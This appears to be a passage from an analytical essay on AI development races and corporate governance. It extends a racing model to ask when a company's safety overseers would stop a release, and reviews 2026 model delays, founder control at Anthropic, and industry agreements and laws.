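| Leader's advantage in capability | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A close race is therefore more dangerous than an uneven one, and a small reduction in hostility can lower the risk considerably. Adding competitors usually raises the risk, as does giving teams information about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* equal to 1, the average risk is 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities, but 50% if neither knows even its own. Without that knowledge, each team chooses a moderate level of safety instead of reacting to a rival just behind it.

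### Why an overseer might decline to stop a release

Armstrong and colleagues do not include overseers in the model, but one can add them. Suppose A's overseers can hold back its AI until safety reaches 1. A's score then falls to −0.3, and B can win with any safety level below 0.8. If B knows that A will wait, it has no reason to take more risk than it needs to win, so it chooses a safety level just under 0.8. Holding A back cuts the risk of disaster from 80% to about 20%.

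The stop is good for the public, but A's overseers may still refuse to use it. Letting A race gives A a 20% chance of success, while stopping A gives B an 80% chance. The overseers will therefore prefer to race only if they think B's success is worth less than a quarter as much as A's. They could think this if they believe their own company is uniquely fit to manage the technology. Overseers with a safety mandate should be suspicious of that belief, because it also suits the managers.

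The result changes if B does not respond, perhaps because its managers do not believe in the danger or because a third company is close behind. Suppose B keeps its safety at 0.1 whatever A does.

| How B behaves | Risk if A races | Risk if A's overseers stop it | Who should decline to stop A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B takes only the risk it needs to win | 80% | About 20% | Only overseers who value B's success at less than a quarter of A's |
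| B always keeps its safety at 0.1 | About 70% | 90% | Even overseers who do not mind who wins |

In the second case, A can win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better than leaving the race to B. A conscientious overseer with no loyalty to the company should then let the release go ahead, but insist on as much safety as A's lead allows. Her refusal to stop the release would be right, although it would look exactly like capture by management.

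Anthropic's argument for its new policy assumes something close to this second case. The evidence is mixed. Amodei claims that rivals copy good practice, and OpenAI agreed in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. But promising access to evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, and Amodei did not claim that any competitor slowed down when Anthropic held back a model earlier in the year.

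The model also assumes that the first company to finish takes everything. In 2026 several developers sell AI models of similar ability, and a company that releases one three months late loses some customers and part of its lead, not the whole market. When an overseer stops a release, the result is usually a delay of this kind, so the company loses much less than the model implies. The assumption becomes more plausible if each AI model speeds up work on the next. Anthropic described such a "virtuous cycle" to investors as a possible competitive advantage, according to Mint. A stronger advantage of this kind would make it harder for the trustees to justify a delay.

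Some safety precautions slow a company down, but others make the product better, because customers want models that follow instructions and stay within their permissions. Managers need less persuading to adopt precautions that improve the product, so overseers can save their authority for those that only cost money.

### Who slowed down in 2026

Companies delayed models in 2026 despite competition. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release one generally until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. Until then, it offered them only to a limited group of partners for defensive work. He thought the delay had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. OpenAI paused part of its training in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

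| Delay | Who explained it | Overseers' known part |
|---|---|---|
| General release of a Mythos-class model, February to June 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | None disclosed |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning pauses, August 2026 | OpenAI, as its own decisions | None disclosed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's head of safety systems | None disclosed |
| Two unnamed OpenAI models, before May 2026 | Zico Kolter, chair of the safety committee | The committee formally requested the delays |

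Managers appear to have made the three largest decisions. Overseers may have influenced these decisions without a vote, but only Kolter's testimony shows that overseers asked for a delay. These cases are good evidence that competition does not force every company to release as soon as it can, but weak evidence that formal separation works, because careful managers could have made the same decisions without overseers.

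Some of the restraint may have had other causes. thezvi agrees that the measures on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to take several of them. OpenAI's August pauses followed the Hugging Face attack, when carrying on as before would have been hard to defend. A harder test would be a delay that overseers demanded and managers opposed while a rival was about to release, but no such case is public.

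### Does founder control protect the mandate?

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so a hostile bidder cannot win by offering shareholders a higher price, which is the danger in Hart and Zingales's example. The founders' majority also lets the company lose money for a year on safety grounds without an investor revolt. Each founder still has more than $20 billion in shares at stake, though their pledge to give most of this away reduces their personal gain.

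Founder control protects the founders' priorities, whether or not those include safety. At xAI, it made dropping the company's public benefit status easy. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of the votes in its parent company when Google ended DeepMind's hopes of independence, so pressure from impatient shareholders can hardly explain that decision. Anthropic's founders may well be more committed to a safety mandate than most investors, but their control protects the mandate only as long as that is true.

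Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who was the first to apply amoral drift to AI companies, told NPR that Anthropic's founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights" in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for more tests. NPR reported that the Trust can be dissolved if all seven founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve, so a single founder can prevent it. But if all seven agreed, they might already have the shareholder majority they needed, depending on whether Founder LLC's votes count.

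Two other Harvard scholars, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, worry about overseers with too much power. In a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, they argue that letting self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice has been tried only once before, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In their view, those guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of the mission. The risk is real, but one company is a small sample, and Denmark's self-perpetuating foundations have not made their companies less profitable than others. However, the Danish foundations own a large part of the companies they control, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company.

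### Agreements and laws that bind rivals too

The simplest way to make a stop power usable is to hold rivals to the same limits. If A and B both had to reach a safety level of 0.8, A would still win, and the risk of disaster would fall from 80% to 20%. A's overseers would no longer have to choose between safety and the company's place in the race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, as well as joint projects and other ways to build trust between teams.

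Such an agreement needs checking because, with A at 0.8, B could win by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.6. Inspectors would have to examine what each company does before release. They should also be careful about what they pass on, since the model suggests that knowing a rival is close behind encourages risk-taking. An inspector could tell B that A has kept its promise without revealing how capable A's AI system is.

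Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, which suggests that managers feel the same problem as overseers. Voluntary agreements are still fragile because a company that believes it is about to fall behind has a strong reason to leave, and because competition law may treat an agreement between rivals to delay their products as a cartel unless a government approves it.

Companies would find it harder to opt out of a law. In June Amodei argued that governments should be able to block the release of a model. If a regulator could do this to every company, an overseer could ask for a delay without losing customers to a less careful competitor, at least within the same country. The rule would need to cover training and internal use as well as releases, since companies could otherwise keep racing to build and use models they hadn't released.

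Companies also try to shape the laws that would bind them. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's reading, set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. Overseers could reasonably ask to approve a company's position on safety legislation, because a weak law makes their own power harder to use.

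On 12 November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the risk that people will lose control of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety. An order against all five would leave none of them at a disadvantage to the others. The groups first have to persuade a judge that they have a right to bring the case.
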